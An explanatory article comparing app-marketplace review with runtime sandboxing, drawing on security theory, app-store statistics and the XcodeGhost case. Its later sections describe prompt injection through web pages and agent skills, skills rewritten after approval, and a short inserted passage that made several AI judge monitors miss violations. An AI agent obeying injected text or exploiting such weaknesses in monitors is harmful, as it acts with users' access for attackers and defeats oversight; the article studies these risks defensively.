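# Vetting third-party tools at the marketplace versus constraining them at runtime

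## What does it mean to vet a tool at the marketplace or to constrain it at runtime?

A third-party tool is software, or a set of written instructions, that an outsider writes and a user adds to a platform such as a phone, a web browser, a programming language or, more recently, an AI assistant. Examples include phone apps, browser extensions, packages of reusable code and assistant plugins. People mostly find these tools through a marketplace, which is a store, registry or directory that lists them for users to install. This gives users far more software than any platform company could write, but it also puts strangers' code on their machines.

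The company that runs a platform can inspect a tool before listing it, restrict it while it runs, or do both. Admission review is any check, by people or machines, that decides whether a tool or an update may enter the marketplace. Runtime enforcement is the set of limits that the platform applies to a tool while it runs, regardless of who wrote it. Apple does both on the iPhone. Its *Intro to app security for iOS and iPadOS* explains that every app outside the EU has to come from an identified developer and pass automated and human review, and that the operating system then enforces measures meant to keep even an approved app from compromising other apps or the system.

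### One notes app, from publisher to removal

An imaginary note-taking app, the work of a two-person company, shows where each control acts.

The first check is of the developer's identity. According to Apple's *App code signing process in iOS, iPadOS, tvOS, visionOS, and watchOS*, the company verifies the real-world identity of every developer before issuing the certificate needed to submit apps, partly because a named person has more to lose by publishing something malicious. Google is extending a similar check to Android apps from outside its own store. Frey (2025), in *A new layer of security for certified Android devices*, compared it to the ID check at an airport, which is separate from the screening of bags. Google confirms who the developer is but does not review what the app contains, so a verified developer can still publish a harmful app. The check is meant to make it harder for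 that developer to publish another one after Google takes the first down. Pogorelec (2026), in *Android developer verification will reach every install source*, reports that the check has applied since September 30, 2026 at participating stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, and that Google will begin extending it to every other country in January 2027. Students and hobbyists can still share an app with up to 50 devices without showing government ID, and experienced users can install unregistered apps if they accept the risk.

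Next the company submits the app, usually with a permission manifest, which declares the access the tool needs. In *Appstore security*, a report for the EU's network and information security agency, ENISA, Dekker and Hogben (2011) describe the checks that can follow. Static analysis examines the code without running it, looking for forbidden system functions or fragments of known malware. Dynamic analysis monitors the app as it runs. Hopper, a Microsoft tool of the time, ran each submission for some hours and tracked memory use, performance and stability. Some questions need a person, such as whether the notes app is made to look like another company's product. Because human review is slow, Dekker and Hogben suggest using automated results to decide which apps get it. The standard that reviewers apply can be modest. Apple says its review helps ensure that apps "generally operate as described"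 and have no obvious bugs or other notable problems.

Apps are also digitally signed. A digital signature is a cryptographic seal over the app's files that no longer matches if anyone alters them. It shows who signed the app and that the files have not changed since, but not that the app is harmless, because malware signed by its own author also has a valid signature.

When a user installs the notes app, the device verifies the signature and the user approves the installation. Google's *Android developer verification* (2026) announced that, from June 2026, most Android devices would receive a system service that also checks during installation whether the developer has registered. This extends the marketplace's identity check to apps distributed outside Google's marketplace.

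Runtime controls take effect when the app first runs. The operating system starts the app in a sandbox, an isolated environment that gives a program access only to listed files, devices and network addresses. The app can open its own notes but not the banking app's data. If it offers voice notes and needs the microphone, the user sees a permission prompt to allow or refuse access. Apple devices also check the signature on executable code as they load it into memory, to catch changes since the last installation or update. Dekker and Hogben also want monitoring at this stage, with devices showing users what each app has been doing, including how much it has used the network.

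Some months later the company ships an update that adds shared notebooks. In Dekker and Hogben's model, an update goes through the same acceptance check as a new app, though they recommend prioritizing popular apps so that security fixes do not wait in a queue. The sandbox applies to the new version as soon as it runs, whether or not anyone has reviewed it. But templates that the app downloads from the company's own server may never be reviewed.

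The last stage is removal. The user may delete the app, or the marketplace may revoke it. Revocation can mean taking the app off the list, which leaves installed copies running, or disabling those copies remotely. For remote revocation, devices check periodically for revoked apps and uninstall any they find. Dekker and Hogben acknowledge that people dislike companies deleting things from their phones, and they would tell users the reason and let them opt out where that endangers nobody else.

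### Judging the tool and limiting it

In admission review, the marketplace assesses who made a tool, what its code contains, and whether its description is honest. Runtime enforcement limits what the tool can do, without anyone having to judge its author. This is very convenient because the same sandbox works for an honest notes app and a dishonest one, but the dishonest app can still misuse whatever access the user has given it.

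Several controls involve both marketplace vetting and runtime constraint. A reviewer can read the manifest and question why a notes app requests permission to make phone calls. If the platform enforces manifests, the operating system can later restrict the app to what its manifest declares. The marketplace decides to revoke an app, and the device carries out the revocation. Extra access can also be granted at either stage. Dekker and Hogben would let the store approve a sensitive permission during review or let the device ask the user, but they warn that users often cannot make good security decisions, especially when asked frequently.

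Four older ideas from computer security explain why the split matters.

The principle of least privilege holds that a program should have only the access its task requires. A notes app needs its notes and perhaps a connection to one server, but not the address book. Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle in 1975 as one of eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They wanted mainly to limit damage from accidents and errors, and only partly to guard against malice. They added that the principle leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse of a privilege, because fewer programs hold it.

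Ambient authority is access that a program has just because of the account or session in which it runs. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) gives the example of file access on Unix. A program that asks to open a file presents no credential for that file, and the request succeeds or fails depending on whose account the program is using. So a notes program on an ordinary desktop computer, running under Ana's account, can open Ana's tax return, although Ana never decided that it should. A design closer to least privilege would give the program only the file that Ana picks.

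A confused deputy is a program that is led to use its legitimate access on behalf of someone who lacks that access. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler on a shared commercial computer. The compiler had permission to write in the directory where it kept usage statistics, which also held the customers' billing file. It also let each user name a file for debugging output, and one user typed the name of the billing file. The user had no right to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the billing data were lost. In Hardy's analysis, the compiler had authority from two sources and no way to indicate which it was using for which file. The output code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong only when somebody later gave the compiler the extra permission, so a reviewer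 who read it before that change would have been right to approve it.

The check-to-use gap is the interval between inspecting a tool and running it, during which the tool or what it loads can change. MITRE's *CWE-367*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers programs that check a resource and then use it after its state has changed. One of its examples is a browser add-on whose file an attacker could replace after verification but before execution. The interval there is short, but it may be a year between a marketplace's review of the notes app and the day a user opens it. MITRE suggests locking a resource before checking it. A signature does something similar for an app's code, but not for the templates on the company's server. Saltzer and Schroeder addressed the general problem with their principle of complete mediation, which requires a check on every access, and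 they were sceptical of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check.

### Four ways a tool can do harm

"Malicious tool" lumps together cases that call for different controls.

A malicious author builds the notes app from the start to steal, and may give it working features as cover. Identity checks and malware scans address this case most directly. If they fail, the sandbox determines how much the app can steal.

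Somebody can exploit people's trust in a known tool by uploading a lookalike, such as an app with almost the same name and icon as a popular notes app. The deception is in the listing, so a scan of the code may find nothing odd, and Dekker and Hogben want human reviewers for this sort of problem. Verified identities help only if somebody compares the name on the certificate with the name the app is imitating.

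A trusted tool can also change hands. A thief may take over the publisher's account, or the founders may sell the app to a buyer with other plans. The new controller gets the listing, the good ratings and the installed copies, and can ship an update to people who chose the app years ago. A theft gives the rightful owner a reason to complain, but a sale may break no rules. By 2011, Dekker and Hogben had noticed that many apps came from individuals working outside well-protected offices, so attackers would go after developers' passwords. They said a store should treat strange behaviour from a well-known developer as a possible sign of attack.

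Finally, an honest tool can have a flaw. The notes company means no harm, but a bug lets an outsider use the app's access, just as Hardy's compiler let its user use the compiler's access. Reviewers looking for bad intent will find none. Least privilege helps even if nobody has found the bug, because an app that cannot reach the address book cannot leak it.

The four cases differ most in when a reviewer could notice the problem. The malicious author and the maker of a lookalike have to get a first submission past review. The new controller of a trusted app needs only an update, or not even that if the app loads content from a server. The flaw may already have been in the code when it was reviewed.

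### ENISA's five lines of defence

Dekker and Hogben were early in treating review and enforcement as layers of one system. They modelled how apps, updates, complaints and revocations move between developer, store and device, basing the model on the Android and iPhone stores and Mozilla's add-on store. A standard checklist of threat types, applied to every part of the model, gave 132 possible threats. They then sorted the threats under the two things that an attacker needs, which are to get malicious code onto a device and to keep it there. Five defences came out of the exercise:

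- App review, by machines and people, before listing and again afterwards as an app becomes popular.
- Reputation, meaning the visible history and ratings of apps and developers. Most users rate an app on how well it works, so the report asks for a separate channel for security complaints.
- Kill switches, which remove an app from devices that already have it.
- Device security, chiefly sandboxes with a minimal set of privileges, together with signature checks and monitoring.
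- Jails, or walled gardens, which restrict a device to apps from designated stores.

ENISA's announcement, *New report* (2011), presented these as defences that "must be in place" together, and the details of the report show how they depend on each other. A kill switch can undo an app's effects only if the app has stayed inside its sandbox; code that has escaped may need a special removal tool. The store's checks depend on the jail, since an attacker who can easily persuade users to install from elsewhere can avoid review. If the jail is too strict, however, users break it and may lose other protections too. Dekker and Hogben say that review cannot be perfect, but it is still useful because it makes the attacker's work harder and leaves less for the device to contain.

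The scheme came from a threat analysis and consultation with engineers at Google, Nokia, Cisco and Research in Motion, the maker of the BlackBerry. It includes no measurement of how much malware each line stops, and is of little help to a company with a limited budget choosing between a better scanner and a stricter sandbox.

### The same app as a tool for an AI agent

An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by calling tools, running commands and reading outside content. The notes company might want to offer its product to agents as well as to people. It could publish an MCP server, a program that gives agents tools through a common interface called the Model Context Protocol, and the agent would then call defined operations such as "create note". Or it could publish an agent skill, a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads and follows when a request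 seems to call for it. Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025, and several dozen agent products have since adopted the format, according to Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*. Both forms bring in a danger the phone app did not have, prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads steers it away from its user's instructions. This can turn the agent into a confused deputy, which acts with the user's access for whoever wrote the text. The text could be in a web page that the user asks the agent to save as a note, or in the skill itself, which consists of instructions and can draw on whatever access the agent has. The check-to-use gap also returns, because a user's approval attaches to the skill's identity and not to a particular version of its text. Li and colleagues point out that an author who rewrites the instructions after installation therefore keeps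 the user's approval.

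## What can each approach stop in principle?

Nobody can build a scanner for admission review that correctly reports, for every program, whether it is harmful, even for a single, narrowly defined kind of harm. Cohen (1987) proved this for viruses in *Computer Viruses*, defining them as programs that can infect other programs by modifying them to include a possibly altered copy of themselves.

No virus detector can be right about every program. If such a detector, D, existed, somebody could write a program that runs D on its own code and infects other programs exactly when D reports no virus. D would be wrong whichever answer it gave. This is a diagonal argument, which Turing had used in the 1930s on the halting problem to show that no program can determine for every program whether it eventually stops or runs forever.

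Every virus detector fails on infinitely many programs, not just a few contrived ones like Cohen's. If the failures were finite in number, a programmer could add a list of them to the detector and make it perfect, which is impossible. Evans's *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (2017) gives a second proof that starts from ordinary programs. A programmer can take any program P, redirect its file changes to a temporary copy so that P itself can infect nothing, and add an infecting step at the end. The combined program infects only if P finishes, so a perfect virus detector would solve the halting problem.

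Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as sending the user's notes to a stranger. A scanner can, however, check without error whether a program contains a particular sequence of bytes, because that depends on the program's text and not its behaviour.

### Why imperfect scanners are still useful

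These theorems rule out a scanner that is right about every program, but not one that is right about nearly all the programs people submit. They also assume a computer with unlimited memory. On a real machine, a scanner could in principle check every state, but even 16 kilobytes of memory can be in 2^131,072 states, too many for any scanner to step through.

Since no scanner can be perfect, its designers must trade false positives against missed malware. A scanner could avoid all false positives by flagging nothing, or catch all malware by flagging everything. Evans observes that vendors settle between annoying their customers and missing too many real viruses. Cohen had already proposed accepting some errors of both kinds in order to catch a large number of viruses, and noted that any particular virus can be detected by some scheme, but every scheme fails against some virus. Detection rates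 depend heavily on the method. *SkillScreen* (2026) reports that a trained model caught 95.6% of malicious agent skills in its tests, while fixed rules caught 10.5%. But an attacker can keep revising a tool until it passes, so a rate measured on existing malware may not hold for later malware.

A marketplace also has to decide what counts as harmful, and computation theory cannot help with that. Evans's example is a program that replaces advertisements in web pages. The same code could be malware, an ad blocker the owner wanted, or a nuisance the owner accepted in exchange for something else.

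### What a monitor can enforce

Cohen thought that monitoring behaviour would face the same limit, because a virus uses the same system services as legitimate programs. Evans sees no theoretical reason why a behavioural detector could not be perfect, if someone could define malicious behaviour precisely enough. They have different tasks in mind. Cohen wanted to decide whether a given use of a service is an infection, which can depend on what another program will do later. A monitor with a fixed list of forbidden steps doesn't have to predict anything, because it stops a program only when the program is about to take one of those steps.

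*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) considers mechanisms that watch the steps of a single run and terminate the program when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls and most operating system protections work this way. The paper proves that such mechanisms can enforce only safety properties, which are rules of the form "this bad thing never happens". More exactly, a rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it has done so by some definite step, and nothing that happens after that step can undo the violation.

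Schneider's example policy is "no network send after reading a file". The monitor needs only two states, which it can store in one bit. It starts in the first, where the program may do anything, and moves to the second when the program reads a file. In the second state, the program may do anything except send, and the monitor ends the run if the program tries to send. The monitor can enforce this policy without any information about the program's author or purpose.

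Ordinary access control is a safety property too, since a run breaks it at the moment of the forbidden access. Two other common aims fall outside the class:

- Availability, in the sense that a user is never locked out forever. However long the notes app has refused to open Ana's notes, it might still open them at the next step, so there is no moment at which a monitor could declare the rule broken. A deadline turns this into a safety property, but if the deadline is in seconds a monitor still cannot enforce it, because stopping the program does not stop the clock.
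- Information flow, in the sense that an observer can learn nothing about a secret from what the program does. Whether a message reveals the secret depends on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different, and a monitor has only the one run in front of it.

In practice, monitors protect secrets by enforcing a stricter rule than the one people want. A rule against sending anything after reading the secret prevents a program from sending the secret, but it also stops a notes app that has read the secret from checking for an update.

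The stricter rule can also let data out, because, as Schneider warns, it works only if the definition of "send" includes every way of sending, some of them "buried deep within the bowels" of the system. *Tether* (2026) includes a version for AI agents that forbids uploading a copy of a sensitive file unless the agent has since rewritten the copy. This rule is precise if writing and copying are separate, labelled tools, but if the agent has a general command line, the monitor receives each event as a string of text, and the rule can only approximate what its author meant.

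### Static analysis, monitoring and rewriting

Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), put monitoring in one framework with two other methods. One is static analysis, which accepts or rejects a program before it runs. They count virus scanners as static analysis, along with trial runs that always end with a yes or no in finite time. Most automated admission review is therefore static analysis in their sense, even when a marketplace runs the app in a laboratory. The other method is program rewriting, which changes a program before it runs so that the new version cannot break the policy. If the original already complied, the new version must behave equivalently.

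| | Static analysis | Monitoring | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it acts | Before the program runs | During each run | Before the program runs, by changing it |
| A policy it can enforce | The program stops within 100 steps | The program never writes to the disk's boot sector | The program behaves as if a secret file did not exist |
| What it avoids having to do | – | Predict every possible run | Decide whether the program would have broken the policy |
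| A practical cost | Rejects some harmless programs when it has to approximate | Slows the program, and may find a violation late in a run | Users have to trust the rewriting tool |

An untrusted program can list a directory, and the administrator wants nothing in its behaviour to depend on whether a particular secret file is there. To enforce this, a monitor would have to compare the actual run with the run that would have happened without the file, which no monitor can do in general. A rewriter can enforce it by changing the program so that its directory listings omit the file. Programs that would have ignored the file behave as before, and the others behave as if it were absent. A platform uses much the same idea when it gives an app an empty address book in place of the real one.

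In theory, monitoring is strictly more powerful than static analysis, since a monitor could run any static check when the program loads. Runtime enforcement still does not make review redundant. The theorem assumes that both have the same information, and Hamlen and colleagues note that real monitors seldom analyse a program's text at all. If the reviewer has the source code and the monitor has only the compiled version, each may be able to enforce policies that the other cannot. A static check also finds the problem before the program runs, whereas a monitor may find it halfway through a job that somebody then has to undo.

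To enforce a policy, a monitor must also be able to intervene in time, so monitors can enforce fewer policies than Schneider's condition allows. Hamlen and colleagues describe a service that lends a resource to one program at a time and cannot take it back. A program announces that it has finished, the service lends the resource to another program, and the first program then uses it again. A monitor can recognise the violation at that point, but two programs already have the resource.

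This matters a great deal for AI agents because some of their actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends Schneider's result to a gate that must allow or block each of an agent's actions before it takes effect. If the gate has reliable answers to the factual questions in its rules, it can enforce exactly those safety properties whose permitted histories it can recognise with its memory. It cannot enforce "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because it has to decide on each payment at once. A monitor that could hold the payment back until the confirmation arrived could enforce that rule.

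### Allowed actions that do not serve the user

Ray's running example is an assistant that handles email and payments under three rules. It must not transfer more than a set amount to any recipient in a day, send anything after the user revokes its access, or email personal information to anyone outside an approved list. A program can check the first two rules exactly, because it only needs to keep totals and record whether access has been revoked. The third depends on whether a message contains personal information, which only a fallible judge, such as another AI model, can assess.

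Even a perfect check of the message would not establish whether the user wanted it sent. If the notes app has permission to upload notes, then backing them up and stealing them may be the same operation on the same files. Hardy's compiler, similarly, had permission to write to the billing file. A rule can restrict the destination, the amount or the order of events, but these only approximate what the user wants, which is not recorded in the run. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes how prompt injection can lead an agent to make a series of tool calls that are individually ordinary but harmful together, while most current defences examine one call or one prompt at a time.

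Knowing where an instruction came from can help a judge model spot unauthorised tool calls. Ray took 123 tool calls and made two versions of each, with identical actions and instructions, changing only whether the instruction came from the user or from untrusted tool output. A judge that saw only the action would therefore do no better than chance. A model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) rated the unauthorised version as more suspicious in 56% of pairs, and one with 7 billion did so in 97%. But the source of an instruction is only part of what determines whether an action is a good idea, and knowing it doesn't help if the user has knowingly installed a tool whose own instructions are the problem.

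A gate that relies on a fallible judge must trade missed attacks against blocked legitimate calls, just as a scanner must trade missed threats against false alarms. Ray ran a small agent through 949 test episodes with planted instructions, and attacks succeeded in 4.7% of them. A gate using the 3-billion-parameter judge cut this to 0.4%, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25% to 18%. A gate using a 7-billion-parameter judge blocked 12% of calls and left attacks at 3.2%, a drop that was not statistically significant. The models were small, so the exact figures are weak evidence about the best current systems. Blocking a call can also lead to a successful attack by changing what the agent tries next, which no test on recorded actions would reveal. In a separate comparison of 389 tasks with and without the stricter gate, the gate prevented 34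 attacks, but 5 others succeeded only when it was present.

### Why most of a scanner's flags can be wrong

The numbers from here on are illustrative. A marketplace receives 10,000 listings, of which 200 are malicious. Its scanner flags 60% of the malicious tools (its sensitivity) and 10% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate).

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 120 | 80 | 200 |
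| Harmless | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,100 | 8,900 | 10,000 |

Only 120 of the 1,100 flagged tools, or 10.9%, are malicious. The scanner is still useful, because it lowers the malicious share from 2% of all tools to 0.9% of those that pass. But if the marketplace rejects every flagged tool, it turns away 980 harmless ones, and if it sends them to human reviewers, about eight of every nine tools they review will be harmless.

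People tend to expect a much higher figure than 10.9% because they think about the scanner's accuracy and forget how rare malicious tools are. This is the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson argued that for this reason the false alarm rate limits a detector's performance. In this example, perfect sensitivity with the same false-positive rate would make only 17% of flags right, while keeping sensitivity at 60% and cutting the false-positive rate to 1.2% would make half of them right. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), Erbacher complained that people in the field still didn't clearly understand what a low false alarm rate means.

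Real base rates can be lower than 2%. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) confirmed 627 malicious skills among 66,157 on ClawHub, a marketplace for agent skills. That is about 0.95%, though the true share may be higher. At 0.95%, about 5% of the imaginary scanner's flags would be correct. Whether a marketplace can use a scanner at all may therefore depend on how many false alarms its staff will tolerate.

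### Adding a runtime layer

Eighty of the 200 malicious tools have passed review. Suppose the platform also has a sandbox and other runtime limits that prevent 70% of malicious tools from doing the harm they were built to do. If that rate holds for the 80, the runtime limits stop 56 and 24 remain harmful. Review alone left 40% of the malicious tools, and the two layers together leave 12% (40% × 30%).

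The multiplication is valid only if getting past review tells us nothing about a tool's chance of getting past the sandbox. The general formula is

P(both layers fail) = P(review fails) × P(runtime fails, given that review failed).

If the tools that pass review are also the hardest to contain, the runtime layer misses a larger share of them. If it stops only 30% of the 80, 56 remain harmful, more than twice as many as before.

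Ordinary testing could easily miss this. Suppose the platform tries its sandbox on all 200 malicious tools, and it contains 116 of the 120 that the scanner catches and 24 of the 80 that the scanner misses. That is 140 out of 200, the same 70% as before. The published figure would be accurate, but anyone who applied it to the 80 tools the scanner misses would expect 24 to get past both defenses, when 56 would. The two averages alone allow any number from 0 to 60, because the 60 tools the sandbox fails on could all be among the 120 that the scanner catches or all among the 80 that it misses. Ray applies bounds of this sort to several judges working together.

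The two layers will probably miss some of the same attacks. A skilled attacker is likely to be better at evading both. More importantly, if a tool's theft looks just like its advertised function, a reviewer will find nothing odd and the sandbox will have no forbidden access to block. The layers may also share a component. If the marketplace uses a language model to review tools and the platform uses another to judge actions, the same misleading text might work on both. When Ray inserted the same 16-token passage (a token is a word or part of one) into the text that 11 different judges read, 8 of them missed significantly more violations, by 20 to 60 percentage points.

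Engineers met the same problem when they tried to make software reliable by having separate teams write several versions of it. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini report in *Modelling software design diversity* that the versions can't be assumed to fail independently, so someone has to assess how much their failures coincide, which is hard.

Overlap can also help the platform. Some malware hides its code well but needs a file or network address that the tool has no legitimate reason to use. The scanner may miss this malware, but the sandbox will block it. If most of the 80 were like that, and the runtime layer contained 90% of the 80, 8 would remain. This is an argument for choosing layers that fail for different reasons, even if neither has the best score on its own.

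### Exposure time and reach

Counting harmful tools leaves out how long each one stays available and how many people install it. Suppose each remaining harmful tool gains 50 users a day until the marketplace finds it and disables every copy. After T days it has 50T users, who have had it for T/2 days on average, so the total exposure is 25T² user-days. A tool disabled after 30 days causes 22,500 user-days of exposure, and one disabled after 10 days causes 2,500.

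On these assumptions, 24 tools removed after 30 days produce 540,000 user-days, and 56 tools removed after 10 days produce 140,000. The platform with worse layers but faster removal therefore does much better. Its advantage is smaller if the tools steal a password the first time they run, because the harm then depends on how many people use them rather than for how long. It still has fewer affected users, 28,000 compared with 36,000. Much of the benefit disappears if revocation only delists the tool.

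Installs are rarely spread so evenly. If 23 of the 24 tools have 100 users each and the last has 100,000, that one accounts for 98% of the people affected. This uneven spread is a reason to review apps again as they become popular, as Dekker and Hogben advise. Reach also depends on what each copy can access. A runtime layer that doesn't fully contain a tool may still confine it to one folder, which reduces the harm to every user from the first day, before anyone notices a problem.

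Scanning can also catch tools that passed the first review. Cohen points out that any particular virus is detectable, so once somebody has reported a tool, the marketplace can search all its listings for copies.

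## How does app store review work, and what has passed it?

Apple and Google publish yearly figures on how much their app stores reject, but these don't include the sensitivity or false-positive rate of their reviews, which one would need to calculate how much malware gets through. More detail about Apple's review came out in 2021, at the trial of an antitrust lawsuit by Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite.

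### Apple's review, step by step

A developer first needs an account. According to Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026), the company refused more than 138,000 developer enrolments in 2025 and closed 193,000 existing accounts over suspected fraud.

When a developer submits an app, software examines it before any person does. During the trial, Apfelpatient, a German news site about Apple, described the steps in order. Static and dynamic analysis check for breaches of Apple's rules, including the use of system functions reserved for Apple. Another check compares the app with others in the store to find imitations.

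A human reviewer then tries the app. According to Apple's *About App Store security*, reviewers check whether the description and screenshots are accurate and whether the app asks for sensitive data it doesn't need. Apple regards the accuracy check as a high barrier to the most common scams for spreading malware, in which the malware poses as a popular app or promises features it doesn't have.

Every update goes through review too. Updates made up 60% of reviews in the trial documents, according to AppleInsider's *First look at App Store human review station on display*. Apple's software now flags suspicious changes in an update so reviewers can concentrate on them. A developer whose submission fails can correct and resubmit it, or appeal, though fewer than 1% of rejections led to an appeal.

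Once an app is listed, Apple relies partly on user reports to discover behaviour that the app hid during review. For most violations, Apple asks the developer to fix the problem. In cases of fraud or malicious activity, it removes the app immediately and can notify the people who downloaded it.

### Google Play's screening

Google describes a similar sequence for Google Play. It verifies the developer, requires testing, and runs pre-review checks that warn of common faults such as a broken privacy policy link. It runs more than 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes. Human reviewers also examine submissions, and in 2025 Google gave them its latest generative AI models to help find complex malicious patterns. Google says its screening also kept more than 255,000 apps from getting excessive access to sensitive data that year.

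Google keeps checking apps after it publishes them, including on people's phones. Play Protect, a scanner built into Android, examines installed apps, whether or not they came from Google Play, and can warn the user or block an app. This narrows the gap between when an app is checked and when it is used. In 2025 Play Protect identified 27 million new malicious apps from outside Google Play. Google does not give the matching number for apps that had passed its own screening, which would be more useful here.

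### What the published totals count

Apple's figures below come from its *2025 App Store Transparency Report*, except the number of reviewers, which comes from an Apple web page quoted in *The Mythical App Store Reviewer Month*, an essay about the limits of review. Google's figures come from its annual post, and a dash means the post doesn't give that figure.

| 2025 | App Store | Google Play |
|---|---|---|
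| Submissions reviewed | 9,100,620 | – |
| Turned away | 2,093,244 submissions | over 1.75 million apps |
| Developer accounts closed | 193,035 | over 80,000 |
| Apps removed after listing | 166,899 | – |
| Human reviewers | nearly 500 | – |

Most of the four million Apple rejections in the second row have nothing to do with malware. Apple cited the "Performance" section of its guidelines, which covers things like crashes and unfinished apps, in about 65% of rejections, and "Safety" in 7%. (It can cite several sections for one rejection.) Apple counts submissions, so an app that fails three times adds three to the total. It later approved 387,087 submissions that it had first rejected.

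Apple rejected over 443,000 submissions for privacy violations, over 371,000 for copying other apps, spamming or misleading users, and over 22,000 for hidden or undocumented features. Apple doesn't say how many of the rejected submissions contained malware.

The removals are also a mixture. Fraud accounts for 90,608 of them, and another 72,271 come from a continuing clean-up of outdated apps.

Apple now rejects a smaller share of app submissions. In 2019 it rejected 36% of 4.8 million submissions, according to 9to5Mac's *App Store review process has over 500 human experts*. In 2025 it rejected 23%. Over that period, submissions nearly doubled while rejections grew by only a fifth. These totals could mean either that developers have learned the rules or that reviewers are letting more through.

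Google's trend has the same problem. heise online's *Google* reports that Google blocked 2.28 million apps in 2023, 2.36 million in 2024 and 1.75 million in 2025. Google attributes the fall to its preventive measures, which discourage bad actors from trying. That may well be right, but a scanner that had become worse at detecting violations would also block fewer apps. heise online's headline calls the blocked apps malicious, but Google calls them "policy-violating", which is a much broader term.

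To tell these explanations apart, the companies would need to estimate how much harmful software they miss. Apple may not have had such an estimate for the iPhone in 2021. Craig Federighi, its head of software, acknowledged at the trial that the company had tools for collecting malware data on the Mac but not on iOS.

### Minutes per app

Epic Games (2021) called Apple's review "cursory" in the findings it asked the court to adopt. Epic had an interest in making review look weak, because it was trying to show that the iPhone did not need an exclusive store. But according to figures in the case, reviewers in 2016 spent an average of 13 minutes on a new app and 6 minutes on an update, and Apple expected each of them to review 50 to 100 apps a day.

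These numbers are roughly consistent at the lower end. If 60% of reviews are of updates, the average review takes just under 9 minutes, so 50 reviews take a little over seven hours. A reviewer who did 100 in an eight-hour day would have less than 5 minutes for each.

Each reviewer's load has fallen and then risen again since the store's early days. Fortune's *40 staffers 2 reviews 8500 iphone apps per week* (2009) reported that Apple had 40 full-time reviewers for 8,500 submissions a week and that at least two of them studied each app, or about 85 reviews per person per working day. MacRumors' *Apple Rejected Approximately 35% of Apps Submitted to App Store* (2021) reported that by the time of the trial Apple had 500 reviewers for 100,000 submissions a week, or 40 a day each if one person looked at each submission. The 2025 total was 175,000 a week, which with 500 reviewers would be 70 a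 day each, or about 7 minutes per submission. In April 2026 an Apple spokesperson put the recent volume at more than 200,000 a week, with an average review time of 1.5 days, most of which must be waiting.

Better software may have made those 7 minutes more productive. Apple says its AI tools let reviewers spend their effort where it matters most, and trivial updates presumably take very little of it. *The Mythical App Store Reviewer Month* argues that hiring more people would not solve the problem, because the hours worked are a poor measure of how well a store is curated. A reviewer can see in 7 minutes that an app doesn't match its screenshots, but the argument clearly holds for some kinds of malware, because even hours of testing might not reveal behavior that starts a month later.

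Some of Apple's own staff doubted the store's defences. Eric Friedman, who led a fraud engineering unit, compared them to "bringing a plastic butter knife to a gunfight", in internal documents that 9to5Mac reported from the *Financial Times*. He also said the review process was more like a greeter at a Hawaiian airport than a drug-sniffing dog. Philip Shoemaker, a former head of app review, put its error rate at around 15% in 2015. Errors can include rejecting good apps, so this doesn't mean that 15% of malware got through.

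Epic and Apple disagreed in court about how much app review adds to the protections already on the phone. Apple argued that human review catches things that software does not. Trystan Kosmynka, its director of app review, testified that his team had found new kinds of threat that the automated tools missed, including apps that pass as one thing and turn into another. Apple also concedes that store security "alone can never be perfect" and aims instead to make widespread attacks too expensive to be worthwhile for criminals.

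### XcodeGhost and infected build tools

In September 2015, iPhone developers in China discovered that someone had altered copies of Xcode, Apple's program for building apps, and posted them on a Chinese file-sharing service. Developers had downloaded these copies because Apple's servers were slow to reach from China. Every app they built with them contained extra code that sent details of the phone to an outside server and could receive instructions from it.

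Researchers at the Chinese internet company Alibaba analysed the code and named it XcodeGhost. The American security company Palo Alto Networks then identified dozens of infected apps, including WeChat, which hundreds of millions of people used. The altered copies of Xcode had been circulating for about six months. According to internal Apple emails that became evidence in the Epic case, 128 million customers had downloaded more than 2,500 infected apps. The emails also show managers discussing whether to notify all those customers.

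It is hard to see which step of the review should have stopped this. The developers were real companies with verified identities, and they didn't know about the extra code. Their descriptions were accurate. They signed their apps after the infection, so the signatures were valid. A reviewer who opened WeChat saw it working normally. A scan for known malware could not detect XcodeGhost until someone had described it. Apple might have noticed the same unfamiliar code in apps from unrelated companies, but such apps routinely share code because many of them use the same advertising and analytics packages.

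Apple removed the infected apps it had found and asked developers to rebuild them with a genuine copy of Xcode. Apple said it had no information that anyone had used the code to do harm. The phone's sandbox also limited the extra code to what each infected app could itself access.

### Behaviour that was absent during review

In 2013, researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology got a test app through Apple's review and then made it behave maliciously, showing that an app's behaviour can change after approval.

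Criminals now routinely change apps after they have been approved. In 2025 Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps that it had approved as ordinary games or utilities, such as puzzles or calculators, and that were later changed to commit financial fraud. The store holds about 2.2 million apps. The removals were probably partly a success for monitoring and partly a failure of review, but Apple does not say how long the 59,000 apps were available or how many people installed them, so nobody can tell which they mostly were.

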